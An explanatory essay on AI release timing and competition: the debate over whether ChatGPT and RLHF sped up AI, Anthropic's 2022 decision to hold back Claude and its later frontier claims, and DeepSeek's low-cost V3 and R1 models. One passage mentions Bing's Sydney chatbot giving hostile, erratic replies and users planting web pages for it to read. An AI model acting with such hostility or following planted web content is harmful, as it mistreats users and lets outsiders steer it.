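Christiano also made an argument for early release that would hold even if ChatGPT's effect were larger than he thought. He argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI systems for longer. Fewer people would invest, so progress would be slower at first. But the unnoticed capability would be an overhang, and people would react faster and more abruptly when they discovered it than if they had found out earlier.

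Christiano made the same argument about spending. If companies spend less now, they will have more room to increase spending suddenly later. If AI becomes able to transform the economy when the largest training run costs $1 billion, the richest companies could raise that to $10 billion almost at once, leaving society little time to react to the result. If the largest run already costs $10 billion, another tenfold increase is much harder to pay for. He therefore preferred that training runs already be more expensive by then. He also expected most useful safety research to happen when researchers could work with systems close to the dangerous ones, so extra years with weak systems would be worth less than they seem. He thought these effects together cancelled most of the benefit of going slower.

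Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly argued in February 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would probably slow the progress that followed, because there would be less spare computing power to exploit. This argument is hard to apply to ChatGPT because a popular chatbot leads companies to buy more chips, which adds to the computing power available for later AI development.

*AI #16*, an issue of a newsletter on LessWrong, quotes Altman as losing sleep over the idea that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". The newsletter calls this worry misplaced because founding OpenAI and choosing its general path were more likely to have been mistakes, unless the error was to "get everyone excited about AI".

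Habryka most feared getting everyone excited about AI. Even if ChatGPT moved investment forward by only a few weeks, it might also have brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out or gone in more slowly. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI companies, and that regulation would be much harder once both were committed to AI.

Another commenter answered that large companies might support regulation, because they can afford costs that would badly hurt smaller rivals. Sudden, visible AI progress might also lead the public to support it, the commenter added. Christiano conceded that an early awakening could be a good thing. So the entry of big companies could have slowed AI down in a way that the estimates in weeks leave out, or it could have made every later attempt at restraint harder.

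Another reader questioned whether a late shock had to produce a rush, and wrote that it would be better if people who discovered the overhang collectively decided not to rush forward. Christiano assumes that they would rush, and Google's announcement of a competitor within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release supports him on that point. But Google's response also counts against early release, because it shows how quickly one company's product can change another company's plans.

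Christiano's two arguments are in tension, because the speedup and the overhang prevented both depend on how long the public would otherwise have stayed unaware. If GPT-4 would have drawn the same attention 15 weeks later, ChatGPT sped up AI development very little, but it also prevented only 15 weeks of extra overhang. If the public would have stayed unaware for years, the early release may have prevented a much bigger shock, but it also brought forward years of investment. A large benefit with little speedup would require something else, such as safety researchers or governments making unusually good use of the extra 15 weeks.

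### Bing's chatbot and the part that RLHF played

Habryka was criticizing RLHF research, so his argument depended on both ChatGPT's effect and how much of it was due to RLHF. He thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and called it approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano pointed out that this was wrong, because GPT-3.5 had a much stronger base model. He thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, and that designing it for ordinary users and making it easy to access mattered more.

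In February 2023, users soon drew hostile and erratic replies from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that continued Habryka's side of the argument relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney to imitate chat transcripts, without OpenAI's RLHF. If Gwern was right, Sydney showed what a company could do with the next best method. The comment called the result "economically unviable", which would mean that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell.

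The comparison has several weaknesses. Gwern's account was a guess. Another commenter accepted it but thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those had gone through RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, and users planted pages for it to find, which they couldn't do to ChatGPT because it didn't search the web at the time. And because Bing ran on GPT-4, the two chatbots had different underlying models as well as different training.

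"Unviable" also proved too strong, because Microsoft kept the chatbot online and limited the length of conversations.

Still, Sydney exposed a gap in the case against RLHF. Christiano had relied on comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which found real but modest gains on ordinary tasks. One reply pointed out that average scores on such tasks are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies hold back products largely because they fear bad answers. Meta's withdrawal of Galactica fits that explanation. Even text-davinci-002 relied on human judgement, since OpenAI had trained it to imitate the model outputs that reviewers rated highest.

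If RLHF was necessary for ChatGPT, it matters who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built it or something equally good without him. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams in organizations with no link to Christiano's circle, and discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind's use of RLHF for its chatbot Sparrow is weak evidence that others would have developed it independently, because Geoffrey Irving had led RLHF work on language models at OpenAI before he moved to DeepMind.

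People still make the wider complaint about safety research, even though the argument over ChatGPT has ended. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Christiano's general answer to this complaint was that safety researchers are few and most aren't trying to speed anything up, so their share of total progress should be small unless the details of a case show otherwise. RLHF may be such a case, because it was a small project that was later used in the most successful AI product of its time.

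### The investment record

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* counted about $96 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2023, close to Habryka's 2023 guess of $100 billion for new companies. Generative AI, which produces text and images, received $25.2 billion, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. That increase is about twice the $10 billion that Habryka credited to ChatGPT.

Other figures for the same year show no jump. The Stanford report's figure for total investment, which includes mergers and other corporate deals, fell by about a fifth, to $189 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $31 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, while Meta's spending fell from about $32 billion to $28 billion. The big increases came in 2024, when Alphabet spent over $52 billion and Meta about $39 billion.

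The totals fit several explanations. ChatGPT could have had a large effect that appeared only in 2024, because data centres take time to plan and build. It could also have had little effect, with companies in 2024 reacting instead to GPT-4 and to their own sales. Or it may have prevented a deeper fall in 2023, when high interest rates were discouraging investment of all kinds.

ChatGPT's share is hard to isolate because the whole industry found out about it in the same week, which left no similar companies unaware of it to use as a comparison. Even Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is ambiguous, because the two companies were reportedly in talks before the launch. Board papers from Google and Microsoft might show which projects they approved because of ChatGPT and which they only approved sooner. Published spending totals combine those projects with warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing,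 and they rise or fall by more than $10 billion in a year for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

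## The Claude chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

Months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic had a chatbot but decided not to release it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021 to work on AI safety.

According to its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had begun to offer Claude to users because it judged that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic fully launched Claude on 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4.

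This explanation implies that Claude was ahead of anything the public could use in 2022. Outsiders had no access to the model, so they couldn't check whether this was true.

### What the delay cost and what it gained

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic felt free to join the race once another company had started it, but he said the delay meant that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

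By then the effects of ChatGPT's release were widely known. The 2023 essay warns that rapid progress may trigger competitive races, but it attributes the delay to safety research and caution about demonstrating new capabilities. The two explanations are compatible, though the later one makes the decision look more far-sighted.

"A few months" is plausible. Anthropic released Claude 15 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had strong reasons to hurry. If it had needed the same time to prepare a launch in 2022, Claude would have appeared between mid-June and mid-September, depending on when in the spring its training ended, or roughly two and a half to five and a half months before ChatGPT.

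The delay could have postponed the chatbot boom by at most those months, and only if Claude would have started one. Anthropic might have sold it quietly to programmers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, and attracted little notice. Starting the boom three months later would also probably delay powerful AI by less than three months. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's whole effect on the arrival of AGI was one to four weeks.

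Amodei also called the decision a "one-time overhang". If Christiano's view of overhangs is right, the more abrupt reaction when ChatGPT appeared undid part of what the world gained by waiting. Critics of Anthropic see the delay of a few months as a small correction to its founders' earlier work. Members of the founding team had developed scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data, and had led the training of GPT-3.

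### The delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the delay as an example. The study examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It focuses on *costly signals*, which are statements or actions that will damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it backs down or fails to keep its word. Observers learn more from what a company gives up than from what it promises, because a careless company can promise caution as easily as a careful one.

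They describe four ways to send such a signal:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment in front of an audience.
- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building test facilities.
- *Reducible costs* also come up front, but the sender can earn them back later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.
- *Installment costs* fall in the future instead of the present.

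Imbrie and colleagues classify Claude's delay as an installment cost, which in this case they define as a fixed cost that the sender cannot offset over time. Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue and, in their reading, did not expect to make it up later with a larger market share.

They contrasted this with OpenAI's system card, a long document on GPT-4's risks that the company published when it announced the model. They thought the card did less to convince people of OpenAI's caution because the company had already released ChatGPT and other companies had rushed to respond. By waiting until someone else had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur.

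Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the paper, but she did so in her role as a CSET director. Altman reportedly tried to remove her from the board over it, shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023.

Let C be the profit a company expects to lose by waiting. A company that cares about avoiding a race would give up as much as V to avoid it, and one that doesn't care would give up only a smaller amount, v, perhaps for the good publicity. Waiting reveals to observers which kind a company is only if v < C < V, because both kinds would wait if C were below v and neither would if it were above V.

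The relevant cost is the one Anthropic expected in 2022, which was probably much smaller than the actual cost. OpenAI's staff guessed that ChatGPT would get at most 100,000 users in its first week, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to expect more for Claude. Amodei's phrase "very commercially expensive" describes the outcome, and doesn't show that Anthropic would have made the same choice had it known the cost in advance.

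Companies also hold products back for other reasons. LeCun, for example, attributed Google's caution with chatbots to fear for its reputation. Anthropic had no search business to protect, so its delay is better evidence of concern about a race than Google's.

The signal was also almost unknown while Anthropic was sending it. *Core views* came out more than three months after ChatGPT, and a rival can't respond to restraint it doesn't know about. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* partly allows for this, noting that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

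### Whether word of Claude reached OpenAI

A LessWrong commenter's best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this a probability of only about 30% and called it one of many possible explanations.

If a rumour about Claude helped prompt OpenAI to release ChatGPT, Anthropic's delay gained less than Amodei thinks, because training Claude helped to end it. But OpenAI didn't need a leak to know that chatbots were feasible, since it had trained InstructGPT itself and DeepMind had already described Sparrow. The rumour could have affected when OpenAI launched more than whether it did.

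Another commenter replied that Anthropic could have added to the pressure on OpenAI and still have shown restraint. The reply ranked a developer's options from least to most by how much they speed up AI: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it. If the leak happened, Anthropic aimed for complete secrecy but ended up with competitors hearing about what it had built. A third person pointed out that knowing something is possible is often most of what a rival needs to copy it. That applies better to an idea such as a helpful chatbot than to a result that depends on a clever trick.

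### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Many people who followed Anthropic believed that it had promised to stay behind the frontier. Its written statements promise less than that.

In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. These statements cover publications and demonstrations, and do not limit what Anthropic may train. They also concern the rate of progress, which is different from the frontier. ChatGPT plausibly raised the rate while hardly moving the capability frontier. A company that releases a record-breaking model one week before a rival releases an equally good one moves the frontier but barely affects the rate.

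In the same essay, Anthropic argued for working with the largest models. It thought that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turned out to be very dangerous, proving it would require large models. Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off: safety research could speed the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

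Matuschak, in his note *Anthropic*, objected that the essay never discusses incentives. He wanted an argument for why the company's founders, funders and staff would resist the strong pressure they would all face to accelerate. He also found nothing on how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, which is the question the delay of Claude raises.

Amodei went a little further on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He thought Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other companies' models, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could easily take this to mean that Anthropic should stay slightly behind. But in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that after ChatGPT the company had done a lot "to stay on the frontier". And in a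 leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic gave a reason not to fall behind, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

The stronger version of the promise rests on people's memories of private conversations. According to commenters on LessWrong, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, left a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". Gwern described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, and would catch up only after someone else moved first. Gwern published this account about 17 months later, but the conversation took place before anyone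 knew how ChatGPT would do, so it supports Amodei's claim that fear of a race was part of Anthropic's thinking in 2022.

Some Anthropic employees remember it differently. One wrote that before joining he never had the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He had understood that it would think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety. Others reportedly said that staying behind had been a priority at the time but never a policy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* summarized the claim as being that senior staff had privately given people in AI safety the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art, "although nobody has quotes".

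### Claude 3

The dispute became heated in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as better than its competitors' models on most common tests. One critic argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not the claim was true, because either the advertisement was false or the company was doing what it had let people think it wouldn't do.

Defenders replied that Claude 3 hadn't moved the frontier much. Apart from its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, they thought it did little better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and worse than OpenAI's November 2023 version. This defence requires doubting Anthropic's own marketing, and Anthropic apparently didn't use it. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion of the next model, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models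 significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at its release. This too is one person's report of a private exchange, though the reported answer is unambiguous.

Amodei may have meant only to describe current plans when people heard a promise, or he may have changed his mind after ChatGPT started the race. Some critics suspect the ambiguity was deliberate, because the impression helped Anthropic attract money and staff from people worried about AI. The investor pitch makes that suspicion harder to dismiss. Gwern thought the pitch and the private assurances could be consistent, because a company can be far ahead of new entrants without releasing its best model. Others doubted that anyone raises billions of dollars by promising to sell an inferior product. On the public evidence, Anthropic made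 no written commitment to stay behind, and it did little to correct people who thought it had.

The case against releasing Claude 3 can be made even if Anthropic broke no promise. Someone in the discussion *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* supposed that OpenAI would respond by releasing its next model three months early. OpenAI would be unlikely to save that time by cutting training, because it would need a model better than Claude 3, but it might cut safety testing or product development. Shorter testing could then become a habit that carried over to later, more dangerous models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. That gap doesn't suggest it rushed, though it released other models in between.

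### Limits on release and limits on training

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to safety measures. A rule of staying behind competitors would have let Anthropic match a dangerous model once a rival had released one. To avoid a "race to the bottom", the policy did not accept a rival's release as a justification for Anthropic to release a dangerous model of its own. But it did allow Anthropic to release a model far ahead of every competitor's if Anthropic judged it safe, which a rule of staying behind would forbid.

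A limit on training also needs a measure of how far a new model has advanced. In 2024, Anthropic ran its full set of safety tests when a model reached four times the *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach that threshold, though it solved 64% of the problems on an internal programming test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. One commenter thought a jump of that size should have been enough to trigger the full tests.

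Another commenter worried about cheap models. A developer can train a small model on more data than usual, which takes more compute but makes the model cheaper to run. Suppose it uses three times as much compute on a small model that performs no better than its last large one, and then three times as much again on a new large model. Each step is below the fourfold limit, yet the new large model used nine times the compute of the old one. Someone pointed out in reply that if effective compute depends on predicted performance, the first step adds nothing to effective compute and the second crosses the threshold. How well the limit works therefore depends on how Anthropic calculates effective compute, which commenters had not seen explained in detail.

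In 2022, Anthropic limited release but kept training. The public gained no new ability, but the capability frontier includes every existing system, released or not, so it could still move inside the company. Anthropic could also use its models in its own research, and *Core views* already mentioned programming models that made AI researchers more productive. Conversely, a company that trains no new models but keeps releasing products can still help advance the frontier. It can cut prices or build a product as popular as ChatGPT, and so attract the investment that pays for other companies' training runs.

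Anthropic held back another model on 7 April 2026. The Next Web reported that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview too powerful for public release, after the model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and restricted it to about 50 vetted partners. This time Anthropic disclosed the model publicly. *The Deferral Trap* notes that the Mythos system card ran to 244 pages, even though Anthropic did not plan a public release. Rivals might have had to rely on rumours about Claude in 2022, but they could read what Mythos could do. That disclosure makes the restraint easier to verify and also gives competitors a target.

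Limits on training have become weaker. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It no longer promises to hold back if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* describes this change as racing instead of delaying. In TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a company spokeswoman says that "the policy environment has shifted towards prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", while talk of safety has made little progress in Washington.

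The published policy therefore contains no commitment to stay behind the frontier. Since September 2026 Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, but under the policy Anthropic's own willingness to pause depends partly on its competitors, and a rival close behind is a reason to continue. In 2022, by contrast, the company waited for a rival to act before it released Claude.

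## DeepSeek's low-cost models of 2024 and 2025

A company that cheaply matches its rivals' existing systems doesn't move the capability frontier, but it may still change the race. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a test case when it released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general language model, and R1 adds training in step-by-step reasoning. Both are *open-weight* models, meaning anyone can download and run them.

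### How V3 saves computation

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, because of a design called a *mixture of experts* (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek split the feed-forward part into 256 small networks called experts, plus one more that handles every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token. The eight with the highest scores process it, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. This takes roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using every parameter would. It doesn't save memory, because the router may choose any of the experts for the next token.

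The experts run on different chips, so if the router favours a few of them, their chips fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which it lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when it was underused. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

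Attention also uses a lot of memory. For every token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, and stores them in a *key-value cache* so it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this cache can become a bottleneck with long texts. Earlier designs shrank the cache by using fewer sets of keys and values, but performed worse than designs that kept them all. DeepSeek's method, *multi-head latent attention*, stores a smaller set of numbers from which the model can rebuild the keys and values.

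V3 has 128 attention units, or heads, per layer. Each would normally store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, or 57 times fewer. At two bytes per number, the cache for a document of 128,000 tokens shrinks from 512 gigabytes to 9. The advantage over most rivals was smaller, since many already used one of the earlier designs.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so when many numbers share one scale, a single very large number can make the small ones round to almost nothing. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale and used more precise numbers for sensitive steps such as attention and routing. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed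 within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Adapting V3 to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final stages of training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

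DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure was based on the rental price of chips, so it also excluded salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from answers generated by an internal R1 model, and the 5,000 chip-hours reported for V3's post-training probably didn't include training that model.

V3 may have benefited from other companies' spending as well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add any on purpose.

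In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued against comparing the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total, as many people had done. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps four to nine times the cost of V3's training run. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's training run used about 4% of the company's chips.

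### R1 and OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1-preview that a model could do much better on mathematics and programming if it learned to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek followed with its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, which its list of releases dates to 20 November 2024 (DeepSeek, 2026).

To make R1, the researchers started from V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text. They first trained a version called R1-Zero entirely by trial and error. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and an automatic check rewarded the correct ones, with a further reward for following the required format. The training method compares each answer's reward, r, with the others in its group:

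A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computation because it doesn't need a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, which an older method uses to predict how well an answer will turn out.

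R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training. It later said that turning V3's base model into R1 cost about $294,000.

The scores below for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models come from DeepSeek's own tests, while those for o1 are OpenAI's.

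| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Mixed mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
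| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

R1 roughly matched o1 and was clearly worse only on science questions. It did not advance the capability frontier, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024 and reported that it scored 96.7% on the same mathematics competition.

R1 moved the price-performance frontier a long way. At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about 1/27 of the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for o1. The difference in cost per task could be larger or smaller, depending on how many tokens each model used to reason. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that R1 sometimes reasoned at excessive length about simple questions.

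### How investors and rivals responded

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips, though DeepSeek had already published V3's low training cost in December. Amodei called the fall "baffling" and suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 hid. The shares had recovered by the end of June.

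Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, though he didn't name them. His statement is direct evidence that R1 affected the timing of a competitor's products.

OpenAI's next release, o3-mini, came out on 31 January at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, far below o1's price. This is limited evidence of R1's influence, because OpenAI had announced the model on 20 December and had already planned to release it around the end of January. R1 may have influenced the price, or the decision to let free users try the model, which Altman announced three days after R1 came out, but neither is clearly a response. R1's influence is clearer in February, when OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning and Altman credited R1.

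Companies did not cut their spending on chips. Microsoft had announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI data centres before R1 appeared, and Meta had announced $60–65 billion in total capital spending before Nvidia's shares fell. Both kept to their plans. On 4 February, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion, up from $52 billion in 2024, though it had probably started planning that budget before R1 appeared two weeks earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently.

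### Amodei's argument about reinvested savings

Amodei argued that developers would spend such savings on stronger models. He supposed that a model costing $10 million to train could do 40% of important coding tasks and one costing $100 million could do 60%. A method that doubled efficiency would cut those costs to $5 million and $50 million. A company could keep the savings, but he thought more capable systems were so valuable that it would still spend $100 million or more. On the curve implied by his figures, a $100 million model could then do about 66% of the tasks.

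This combines the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe with Amodei's prediction that budgets would not shrink. The spending plans of early 2025 fit his prediction, but they don't show how much of the money went to stronger models and how much to serving more customers.

He also claimed that V3 was no breakthrough. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so by then an equally good model should have cost three or four times less to train. He thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, and that a model that much worse should cost at most half as much. He therefore considered a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's normal, and called V3 "on-trend at best".

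This conclusion depends heavily on how good V3 was. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend with Amodei's factor of two predicts about $3.75 million for V3, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million was behind the trend. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the prediction rises to $7.5–10 million, and DeepSeek was ahead. The scores support Amodei on software and science questions, but V3 did far better than Sonnet at mathematics. Amodei was also judging a competitor, in an essay that argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

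R1's price fits the trend less well. OpenAI had launched o1-preview only four months earlier, at the same price as o1. A fourfold annual decline would cut the price by a little over a third in that time, but R1 was 96% cheaper. Amodei argued that reasoning training was new, so every company was spending little on it and several could produce similar results if they had a strong base model. OpenAI was probably also charging well above its costs while it had no competitor.

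A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls* thought Amodei had passed over the most important result, R1-Zero. The ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known reasoning test, considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because it had learned to reason without human examples. The commenter wondered whether the big companies already knew this could work, in which case the result was new only to outsiders.

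V3 can fit the trend and still contribute to frontier progress, because the trend is made up of improvements like DeepSeek's. The size of its contribution depends on how much other developers gained from it. If V3's methods made a rival's training m times as efficient, and efficiency normally improves fourfold a year, the rival saved 12 × ln(m)/ln(4) months of ordinary progress. A 20% gain saves about seven weeks, and a doubling saves six months. The benefit lasts only until the rival would have found the method anyway, and it is zero if the rival was already using it. Amodei expected American and Chinese companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods that they lacked and use them in training runs costing billions. Since American developers keep their methods secret, outsiders can't tell how many they lacked.

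### What publication changed

DeepSeek arguably did more than continue a trend of falling costs, because it published its methods and gave away its models. Anthropic and OpenAI could also cut their costs fourfold in a year, but start-ups elsewhere learned little from those cuts. After January 2025, a company could start from V3's base model without paying for the $5.6 million training run or the much more expensive research behind it. It could also follow R1's training method, which DeepSeek's researchers summarized as hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers.

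Other researchers quickly built on this work. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) shows how to add DeepSeek's compressed attention to existing models from other developers. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new "Chimera" models made by combining parts of DeepSeek's models. The clearest commercial example is Kimi K2, a model with an architecture close to V3's that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

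Amodei thought the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly, as the leaders spent more on training. It had not ended by August 2026, when The Indian Express's *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* listed Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance as challengers to DeepSeek. Publication is only part of the reason, because Alibaba, for example, already had a strong open-weight model before V3 and would have competed anyway.

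Free weights don't let everyone run V3 at DeepSeek's cost, either. DeepSeek's own set-up used at least 320 chips to generate text and another 32 to read the input. A small company can run V3 on far fewer, but it will struggle to match DeepSeek's cost per token without enough customers to keep hundreds of chips busy.

Publication therefore greatly widened access. Its effect on the capability frontier is less certain. Any such effect would have come from leading developers using the published methods or releasing models sooner because they had more competitors.

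### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek has since both cut and raised its prices. It released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. In May it made a temporary 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. Output tokens then cost $0.87 per million, down from $3.48. Less than three months later, DeepSeek released the finished V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens. According to Infostart's *Már nem a filléres alternatíva* (2026), the August increases ranged from 50% to 1,100%, depending on the model, the type of token and the time of day.

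The higher price came with a better model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored V4 Pro at 53 on its capabilities index and the cheaper V4 Flash at 40.

DeepSeek replaced V4 Pro after a month. On 10 September, it announced V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token (DeepSeek, 2026). Its key-value cache needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation's. DeepSeek claimed that V4.1-Flash was better, faster and cheaper than V4 Pro, and began sending V4 Pro customers' requests to it.

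Output tokens from V4.1-Flash cost $0.60 per million off-peak and $1.20 at peak times. These prices are 70–85% below V4 Pro's August price, but two to four times what V4 Flash cost before the increases. Input that the model has already processed costs $0.003 per million tokens off-peak, which makes it cheaper to run software agents that reread the same files many times.

In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash beat GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks, though OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models by then. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside evidence suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in capability. DeepSeek's position is thus much the same as in January 2025.

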